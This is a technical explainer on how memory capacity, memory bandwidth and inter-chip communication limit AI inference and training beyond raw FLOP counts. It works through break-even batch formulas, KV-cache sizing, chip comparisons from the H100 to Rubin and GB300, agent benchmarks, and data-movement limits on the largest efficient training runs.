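# Memory capacity and bandwidth as limits in AI compute forecasts

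## Why can memory limit an AI chip that has arithmetic to spare?

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train and run AI models. Forecasters usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and rate chips by how many they do per second (FLOP/s). A typical forecast multiplies expected spending by FLOP/$, the arithmetic that a dollar of hardware buys. The result is a good estimate of what the hardware can do only if data reaches each processor as fast as the processor can use it. In some of the most common AI work, data arrives more slowly than that, and a count of FLOP can overstate a chip's useful output several times over, or in extreme cases hundreds of times.

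The main example is a language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes each new token using its weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) learned during training. An AI chip keeps those weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Memory capacity is the number of bytes this memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between it and the processor.

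NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). It does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each. The chip can therefore do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Whether a job can use them all depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved. A job that does fewer than 600 operations per byte is memory-bound on this chip because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, while a job that does more is compute-bound. Engineers call this comparison a roofline model, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends it for judging how well a chip suits a workload.

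### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Running a language model has two stages that do very different amounts of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to every token in parallel. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. With 8-bit weights, a 2,000-token prompt therefore requires about 4,000 operations for each byte fetched, which makes prefill comfortably compute-bound.

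In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. To serve a single user, the chip must fetch every weight from memory for each token, and it does only two operations with each weight. Two operations per byte is about 300 times too few to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. The standard solution is to serve many users together, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. The number of requests that share the fetch is called the serving batch.

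Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts this into one line:

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the serving batch and C the chip's FLOP/s. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. The formula takes the larger of them because a chip can fetch and calculate simultaneously, so the slower activity sets the pace. Setting the terms equal gives the break-even batch:

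b* = pC/(2B)

N cancels, so for this kind of model the break-even depends on the chip and the number format, not the model's size. Below b*, an extra request adds no delay and lowers the cost per token, because more requests share each read of the weights. Once b* is reached, further requests make every user wait longer without reducing the cost per token. An operator with plenty of demand would therefore fill each copy of the model up to b* and send further requests to another copy.

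A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 GB of a single H100's memory. To generate a token, the chip spends about 21 milliseconds (ms) reading the weights and about 0.07 ms on the arithmetic for each request. With one user, it does useful arithmetic about 0.3% of the time. The arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the chip handles about 300 requests at once. Each user receives about 48 tokens per second in either case, but at a rental price of $2 an hour, going from one request to 300 cuts the cost of a million tokens from about $11.60 to about 4 cents. A forecaster who counted only FLOP would assume 4 cents in both cases.

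Real chips run below their specified peaks. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its peak arithmetic and 75% of its peak bandwidth, which lengthens the reading time to 28 ms but leaves the break-even almost unchanged, at about 280. A more important simplification is that the formula ignores the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. The caches for 300 users would have to fit in the 10 GB left beside the weights. Ignoring them is harmless only for short exchanges, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long, multi-step agent sessions now dominate production traffic.

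The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A big batch still uses nearly all the weights, so reading them takes the same time, but the chip does less arithmetic per token. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters per token, the break-even batch is about ten times larger.

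Measurements on current hardware roughly follow the same pattern. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests in progress, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 per second, or 32 per user. Total output rose about sixtyfold, while each user's speed fell by a factor of five. Under the simple formula, each user's speed would stay constant up to the break-even batch. Prefill work and the KV cache probably explain much of the decline.

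Prices also reflect the difference between the stages. Erdil estimates that utilisation, the share of a chip's arithmetic that does useful work, is about 17% when H100s decode with a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and expects 50% or more in prefill. On those figures, output tokens should cost about three times as much as input tokens, which was the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

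### Why more chips help only up to a point

An operator can cut the reading time by splitting the weights over several chips, each of which reads only its own share. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as more chips join. With n chips and a batch no larger than the break-even, Erdil's approximation is:

time per token = 2kt(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

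Here k is the number of exchanges per token, four for each layer, and t is the delay for one hop between chips, about a millionth of a second. The square root appears because the operator slices each weight matrix along both of its dimensions, so that an exchange involves about √n chips and not all n. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, stored at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives:

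| GPUs | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Past about 26 GPUs, adding more makes the model slower. At this optimal number, the time per token varies with roughly the cube root of pN/B, so doubling memory bandwidth cuts it by only about 20%. Erdil checks this against chips from Groq, which keep weights in very fast memory on the processor. These chips have up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 24 times the H100's, yet Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA-based one.

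Erdil concludes that communication delay between chips, more than memory bandwidth, limits how fast a model can answer a short prompt. Bandwidth still determines how many chips the operator needs to reach a given speed, and how many users must share them for the service to be cheap. In Erdil's comparison of NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100, each new generation raised speed at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%, but halved the number of GPUs required.

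Bandwidth can limit how much memory capacity is useful. Reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes about 24 ms. If a service reads everything it stores for each token and generates more than about 41 tokens per second, it would gain nothing from a larger memory on the same chip, because it could not read the extra bytes in time.

### How well do the predictions match real services?

Erdil compared the model with 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed and price of AI services. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the simple version gives a ceiling of 966 tokens per second at 8 billion parameters and 234 at 70 billion. The fastest NVIDIA-based provider reached about 400 and 150. Erdil places both speeds within a factor of two of the maximum on curves that account for limited demand, but the simple ceiling for the smaller Llama model is 2.4 times the observed speed. Comparing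 speeds with a ceiling is also a weak test, because any slower speed is consistent with it.

How speed changes with model size is a harder test of the formula. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly does in one well-known family of dense models, the formula implies that time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had best times of 4, 13 and 32 ms per token. Starting from the smallest model's 4 ms, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the two larger models.

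Erdil's full model adds limited network bandwidth and fixed start-up delays. It initially failed to match one case, the leading provider's combination of speed and price for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil attributes this to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so that reading the weights once can yield several tokens. That would roughly halve the time per token and bring the model into line with the data. But Erdil inferred the technique from the mismatch, and acknowledges that the provider may instead have had faster communication software. The comparison supports using the model for estimates to within about a factor of two, for short prompts.

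### Has memory kept falling behind?

The break-even batch rises when a chip's arithmetic speed improves faster than its memory bandwidth, as happened for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. Their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth between five- and sixfold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

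That arithmetic trend is for 32-bit numbers, and AI developers have since moved to shorter ones. Shorter numbers reduce the bytes a chip has to move, but chipmakers have sped up the arithmetic by more. On the H100, 8-bit numbers take a quarter of the space of 32-bit numbers, but arithmetic on them runs about 30 times as fast, so switching formats alone raises the break-even batch more than sevenfold.

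The pattern has become less uniform since the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists the specifications of the Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's 2026 generation. The listed 8-bit arithmetic per GPU matches the amount calculated from NVIDIA's own figures for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8× |
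| 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 22 | 6.6× |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 288 | 3.6× |
| Break-even batch, 8-bit | 295 | 398 | 1.3× |
| Break-even batch, 16-bit | 295 | 182 | 0.6× |

At 8 bits the gap has grown by only about a third in four years. At 16 bits it has narrowed, because NVIDIA put most of the new arithmetic into shorter formats. At 4 bits the result depends on which specification one uses. NVIDIA advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for inference, which Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* describes as a sparse figure, one that depends on skipping zeros. The training figure, 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives the same break-even as at 8 bits. Memory capacity has clearly lagged, growing less than half as much as 8-bit arithmetic.

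Both chips are NVIDIA GPUs, so the comparison is fairer than most chip comparisons. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that FLOP/s figures for different chip designs can refer to different units of work.

People in the memory business say the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth is growing faster than that. An engineer from the memory maker Micron told a conference in August 2026 that AI arithmetic triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles, according to a Korean news report, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM"* (황, 2026). *Breaking AI's memory wall* (Chen, 2026) also describes bandwidth as growing more slowly than processor performance. Micron sells HBM and has reason to stress its importance, but part of the disagreement may come from whether bandwidth is counted per stack or per processor. The H100 uses five HBM stacks and Rubin uses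 eight, so bandwidth per stack rose only about fourfold in four years, close to Micron's rate. NVIDIA got the rest of the increase by attaching more stacks to each processor.

Buyers have also shifted towards chips with more bandwidth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the growth of total AI chip memory bandwidth at 4.1 times a year, to 70 million TB/s. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The periods may not match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that bandwidth across the industry is falling further behind arithmetic.

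## What do long contexts cost in memory, and can FLOP/s measure inference capacity?

A language model's context is the user's input plus whatever the model has written so far. Each new token depends on the whole context through attention. In every layer, the model turns each token into keys and values, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares another list, the query, with all the earlier keys and mixes the values according to how well their keys match the query. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the chip computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to repeat prefill for every new token.

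The size of the cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts both keys and values. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, and its width is the number of entries in each key or value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 8 bits per number, each token takes 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 MB. A 100-token question needs 16 MB, while a 128,000-token context, about the length of a novel, needs 21 GB.

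### Why bigger batches stop helping

The model's weights leave 10 GB free on a single H100, enough to cache about 61,000 tokens across all requests. At the break-even batch of about 300 requests, each user would get around 200 tokens for question and answer combined. Only seven requests fit with contexts of 8,000 tokens, and even a single 128,000-token context is too large.

NVIDIA's H200 does the same arithmetic per second as the H100, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. With the same weights loaded, it can hold about 433,000 cached tokens, enough for 54 requests of 8,000 tokens each. If memory reads limit speed, the H100 generates about 300 tokens per second in total and the H200 about 1,840, although a forecast based on FLOP/s would count the two chips as equal.

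An operator can also get more capacity by adding chips, but that leaves a second problem. Requests in a batch share each read of the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chip must read all of it for every token. With b requests, L tokens of context in each and c bytes of cache per token, the reading time becomes:

reading time = (pN + bLc)/B

The second term grows with every request. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, once the context passes about 1,500 tokens, reading a request's cache takes longer than doing the request's arithmetic. Beyond that length, decode stays memory-bound at any batch size.

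Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them, enough for the model's weights and 27 contexts of 128,000 tokens. Reading all of this data takes about 24 ms, so each user gets 42 tokens per second, and the chips do useful arithmetic about 3% of the time. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens cost about $3.90, compared with 4 cents for short exchanges at the break-even batch. That is a hundredfold difference with the same model and type of chip. The calculation leaves out prefill and communication delays between chips.

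### How developers shrink the cache

Llama 3 70B already uses one of the main remedies, grouped-query attention. Each layer has 64 query heads, and every eight share one set of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times as large. Sharing makes the heads somewhat less flexible, since those in the same group have to match their queries against the same keys.

Multi-head latent attention goes further and stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this method. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts Kimi's cache at 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or about 35 KB per token. That is about a fifth of Llama's figure, even though Kimi has 14 times as many parameters.

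The memory saving requires extra arithmetic. In decode, the model computes attention directly on the compressed lists, because reconstructing the keys and values at every step would be wasteful. Each compressed list has 512 entries, compared with 128 for an ordinary key, and Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention. A memory-bound chip has unused arithmetic capacity to handle the increase.

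Storing each number in the cache with fewer bits also helps. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the cache's size and the time it takes to read, but rounding errors may make the model less accurate.

| Model and cache format | Cache per token | 128,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B without sharing, 8-bit | 1.31 MB | 168 GB |
| Llama 3 70B as built, 8-bit | 0.16 MB | 21 GB |
| Llama 3 70B as built, 4-bit | 0.08 MB | 10.5 GB |
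| Kimi K2.6, 8-bit | 0.035 MB | 4.5 GB |

Sparse attention reads only part of the cache. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025, scores all the earlier tokens with a lightweight calculation and then applies full attention to the 2,048 that score highest, under 2% of a 128,000-token context. This saves bandwidth and arithmetic but not capacity, because the whole cache has to stay in memory in case the next token needs a different selection. Relevant information can also be left out if its tokens score too low.

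Linear attention also saves capacity, by replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token. This summary can't keep every detail of a long text, so developers usually combine linear-attention layers with full-attention layers. In Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, also from 2025, three layers in every four use linear attention. Only the remaining quarter have a growing cache, so the model's total cache is up to 75% smaller in long contexts.

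### Keeping caches between requests

The remaining remedies concern where the operator stores the cache and for how long. They matter most for agents, which use a model over many steps for tasks such as editing code and running tests. At each step, the agent sends the whole session so far plus a little new material. If the server still has the cache from the previous step, it only needs to run prefill on the new material. Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the input in their agent benchmark comes from cache.

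Reusing the cache saves a lot of computation. Building it for a 128,000-token context with Llama 3 70B would take one H100 about 20 seconds at its peak speed. But the operator has to store the cache while the agent waits for a test to finish or a user to reply, and then route the next request to a machine that can access it. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that reuse drops sharply if successive steps of a session land on different machines.

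Operators can move the caches of idle sessions out of HBM into cheaper memory, such as the server's DRAM or solid-state drives. The 21 GB cache reloads in about a third of a second over a typical 64 GB/s link between an H100 and its server, some 60 times faster than computing it again. The same link is far too slow for decode. If the chip had to fetch the cache over it for every token, the model would generate about three tokens per second, so a session in progress needs its cache in HBM.

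### How much does context length change what the same chips can do?

Epoch AI estimated how much output NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 GPUs could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Buyers had about 3.4 million of these GPUs by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity by FLOP/s. The estimate assumes racks of 72 connected GPUs, answers of 1,000 tokens, and a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user.

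| Input length | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The chips have the same FLOP/s in every row, yet output falls 40-fold when the input becomes 16 times as long.

Memory explains only part of the fall. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length. In the 8,000-token case, each request takes a GB200 rack about 1.5 ms of arithmetic and 0.5 ms of cache reading, and reading the weights adds 869 ms per batch, regardless of batch size. A rack can do prefill for some requests while it reads memory for others, so the larger of the two totals determines how long the batch takes. Arithmetic takes longer than memory reading once a batch exceeds about 870 requests, or only 130 at 25,000 tokens.

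This is the opposite of the Llama example, where long contexts made the break-even unreachable. The Llama calculation covers only decode, while Epoch AI's model also includes prefill and runs every input token through it. Agents mostly avoid that work by reusing cached tokens. If 95% of the 8,000 tokens came from cache, the arithmetic would fall to about 0.55 ms per request, slightly longer than it takes to read the request's cache. Because the weights must also be read, memory would be the bottleneck in batches of up to many thousands of requests. Whether an agent's work is memory-bound therefore depends heavily on how much of its context the operator has kept in cache, which depends on memory capacity.

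Real systems also fall further below their specified bandwidth than below their specified arithmetic speed. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and got the best match at 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes time spent on communication between GPUs, which the model doesn't treat separately. Even so, it is far below the 75% that Erdil assumed for an H100, and it makes memory and communication a tighter limit than the specifications imply.

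### A measure that counts memory

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to counting FLOP/s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and inter-chip communication as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index uses GB300 equivalents, which measure a chip's inference performance relative to NVIDIA's GB300. Epoch AI's older unit, the H100-equivalent, reflects computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts the roughly 800,000 Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents.

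Estimates of growth in inference capacity depend heavily on the measure used. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that the capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore supported about 77% more agent work at the end of the year than at the start. If both rates lasted for two years, a forecaster who counted 8-bit FLOP/s would underestimate the growth in agent capacity by a factor of about three.

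Faster memory can't be the main explanation for NVIDIA's chips. A GB300 has 8 TB/s of bandwidth and does about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, which gives a break-even batch of about 310, almost the same as the H100's. Bandwidth across the industry also seems to have grown too slowly, at about 4.1 times a year. In May, Epoch AI projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4 times a year, the same rate as arithmetic capacity. The 4.6-fold figure is higher than both rates, though the periods differ.

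More likely, buyers moved to systems that improve on older ones in ways that 8-bit FLOP/s don't measure. The GB300 has the same 8-bit FLOP/s as the GB200, but a GB300 rack has about 50% more memory (20.7 TB against 13.4 TB) and 50% more 4-bit FLOP/s. Both are also sold in racks of 72 closely connected GPUs, while H100s and H200s usually come in groups of eight. A larger group can divide a big model's weights among more chips, leaving more of each chip's memory for caches.

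Measurements suggest that the extra memory can matter more than its size implies. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 rack had up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 cost 20% more to run, but its performance per dollar was up to 2.31 times as high. From the specifications, SemiAnalysis had expected at most 1.25 times. Even that estimate is high for decode, because the two racks have identical bandwidth. A job limited only by bandwidth would have had about 17% lower performance per dollar on the GB300.

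SemiAnalysis attributes the surplus to a capacity threshold. Only the larger rack has enough capacity to give prefill and decode their own groups of chips and spread the model across more of them. These are peak gains, so the usual advantage is probably smaller, but they fit the pattern in Li's growth figures.

Thresholds of this kind vary even more between chip designs. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared eight types of AI hardware and found that holding Llama 3.1 70B in memory takes from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the hardware. Groq's design needs the most because each chip's memory, though very fast, is small. For a single 128,000-token request, Groq's chips are among the best options for decode if communication overhead is ignored, but not if it is included. Golden and colleagues conclude that the best hardware changes with batch size, context length and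 model size. A single score for each chip, whether in FLOP/s or GB300 equivalents, therefore assumes a particular mix of work.

### What happens when real systems run agents?

AgentX, which SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026, tests hardware by replaying recorded coding sessions. The text is artificial, but SemiAnalysis keeps the length of each input and output, the pauses between steps, the parts that successive requests share and the points where an agent starts subagents. Contexts can reach a million tokens. The tester sets how many sessions run at once and measures total output, the wait for the first token and the speed after that. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes and includes a warm-up so that the server has caches to reuse.

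The benchmark's results therefore depend on things that no chip specification includes. On its page comparing the GB300 with the H200, SemiAnalysis lists cache capacity, cache transfer between machines and request routing as influences on the result, along with chip speed. Software also affects the result. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements that developers made to widely used serving programs with AgentX as their guide. Each can raise the output of chips that operators already own. A measure built on hardware and chip sales would miss these gains unless someone updated the scores.

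A second agent benchmark, AA-AgentPerf from Artificial Analysis, shows a much larger gap between systems than their specifications suggest. It measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting set speeds. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second each, about 20 times the H200's result. Each GPU in the rack does only about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200 and has about twice the memory.

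AMD's MI355X reached 3,551 in a group of eight. That chip closely matches the GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, so those three specifications can't explain a 26-fold gap. The size of the connected group and the software probably each explain part of it, since Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system itself and AMD might have tuned it better. The speed requirement can also exaggerate differences, because a system that is slightly too slow with a given number of agents isn't counted as serving them.

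These results support Li's case that FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference capacity, and they make a 4.6-fold rise in a year believable. They give less support for projecting that rate forward. Moving from groups of eight GPUs to racks of 72 brings a large one-time gain, and the next increase in size may bring less. Workloads are also changing. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening the input from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of the same chips twelvefold, which would cancel more than a year of growth at that rate.

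## How large can a training run grow before data movement slows it?

Training, like prefill, is normally compute-bound, because the text already exists and the chips can process a batch of millions of tokens in parallel before they update the weights. Data movement can become the limit when a developer divides a batch among more and more chips, because each chip then does less arithmetic for the data it moves.

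In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how far a training run can be divided among GPUs. Their simulator takes the run's total FLOP, searches for the best way to split the work, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

### Why bigger runs leave each chip with less to do

The simulator follows the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. Under this rule, a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes six operations per parameter, two to process it and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with N parameters therefore takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations to train.

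If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data, training takes 100 times as much arithmetic, so the developer needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But a batch with the same number of tokens takes only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much arithmetic per batch as before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch size can roughly double for a model this much larger, which raises the amount per chip to about a fifth of what it was.

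Most of the work in a training run is matrix multiplication, and smaller matrices need more data movement relative to arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers to or from memory. Halving the width therefore cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic and data movement take equally long at a width of about 900, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of anything smaller.

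Developers have four main ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism gives groups of chips different tokens to process with their own copies of the model, and the groups combine their results before each update.
- Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix between chips, as operators do to speed up decode.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass their results along in sequence.
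- Expert parallelism applies to mixtures of experts, and puts different experts on different chips.

Large runs combine these methods because each one requires more communication as it splits the work further. The Falcon-180B training run, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism across 4,096 GPUs.

Pipelines also leave later chips idle until the first results reach them. Developers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. With s stages and m pieces, the idle share is (s − 1)/(s − 1 + m). An eight-stage pipeline is idle 47% of the time with eight pieces and 18% with 32. But each chip normally has to read its weights from HBM again for every piece, so cutting the batch more finely uses more memory bandwidth.

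### Bandwidth, latency and capacity

As a training run is split across more chips, each chip's share of the work shrinks. HBM bandwidth determines how small that share can get before reading and writing memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and network bandwidth determines how small it can get before exchanging data between chips does. Past either point, adding chips still speeds up the run, but less than proportionally. Latency is the minimum time an exchange or a multiplication takes, however small it is. Once latency determines how long the run takes, adding chips no longer speeds it up.

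Combining Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified equations gives a rough rule for the largest run that bandwidth allows at good utilisation:

largest efficient run ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (HBM bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴

Doubling HBM bandwidth would allow a run four times as large, and doubling network bandwidth would allow one 16 times as large. Doubling only arithmetic speed would cut the limit to a sixteenth, although the chips would still finish any given run sooner.

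The rule explains why NVIDIA's H100 has a lower limit than the older A100. Between the two generations, the arithmetic speed of an eight-GPU server rose 3.2-fold, but its HBM bandwidth rose only 2.2-fold and its network bandwidth twofold. The rule predicts that the limit would fall by about a quarter, and in the simulations it fell from 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

HBM bandwidth can stop limiting a training run if the network is fast enough, because the developer can split the model across so many chips that each chip's share of the weights fits in the small, very fast memory on the processor itself. In the simplified equations, H100s reach this point with 4.5 times the usual network bandwidth between servers.

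Memory capacity is not a limit in this analysis. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe it as abundant in large clusters, and they accept a pipeline schedule that removes idle time but uses about twice the memory. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need at least 2.5 million H100s, with about 200,000 terabytes of HBM in total. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, estimates that a model of that scale would have around 15 trillion parameters. Training commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and their associated values, so one copy of the model would need 240 terabytes, or about 0.1% of the total.

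### Where does utilisation start to fall?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider scaling efficient until utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. They also tested hypothetical versions of the H100 with better networks. "Sparse" models here are mixtures of experts.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
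| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, fastest links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| H100, a tenth of the latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, cutting latency raises the limit fivefold and faster links raise it 20-fold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold, because after one bottleneck is fixed, another soon limits the run. The simulations assume that GPUs never fail and leave out some of the data movement in attention, so real runs could slow down earlier.

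### The latency limit

Even a developer who accepted poor utilisation would eventually reach a maximum size, because training involves steps that have to happen in order. With 20 tokens per parameter, the number of updates is 20N divided by the training batch. Each update passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two multiplications per layer each way, so it takes at least 4 × layers × latency. All the updates must fit within the training time, which gives:

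N ≤ (training time × training batch) / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI considers a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. About half of that latency is the minimum time an A100 needs for even a tiny multiplication, and the rest allows for the network. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would consist of about 2 billion updates of 4 milliseconds each.

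Compute grows with the square of N, so doubling the batch size, halving the latency, or halving the number of layers would each quadruple the largest possible run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that this sensitivity makes their estimates uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

### How fast can the batch grow?

The batch can't grow indefinitely because each update relies on an estimate of how the weights should change. More tokens make the estimate less noisy, but beyond some point it is already good enough. McCandlish and colleagues modelled this in 2018 with the formula:

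progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / training batch)

At the critical batch size, each update makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch from there doubles the arithmetic per update but increases the progress by only a third. A better model has a larger critical batch size because its remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect.

Estimates of how fast the critical batch size grows have an enormous effect on the result:

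| Basis for batch growth | Batch growth per tenfold rise in compute | End of efficient scaling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 1.5× | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 1.7× | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| DeepSeek (2024) | 2.1× | 3 × 10³³ |

The DeepSeek figure is the weakest basis for a forecast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call it rather optimistic, and it comes from fits of the optimal batch size, which need not grow at the same rate as the critical batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model, from the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches become wasteful.

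Zhang and colleagues' result has more support. They found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47, and that model size makes little difference if the number of tokens stays the same. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size follows a power law in training tokens. It quotes Zhang and colleagues' formula with a multiplier of 22.91, while Epoch AI has 17.75. Under the simplified equations, this difference changes the limit by only a factor of about two.

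*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) suggests that even Zhang and colleagues' formula may underestimate the critical batch size. The formula gives about 0.9 million tokens for a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, but a small model trained on that much text in the 2026 experiment did almost equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The experiment used a different method of updating the weights, which Epoch AI had named as a possible route to larger batches.

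Developers have already exceeded the baseline. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports a batch size of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule gives about 27 million for a mixture-of-experts model of that size, and Zhang and colleagues' rule gives about 28 million. DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to keep its chips busy, so its batch size shows what is practical but doesn't establish the critical batch size.

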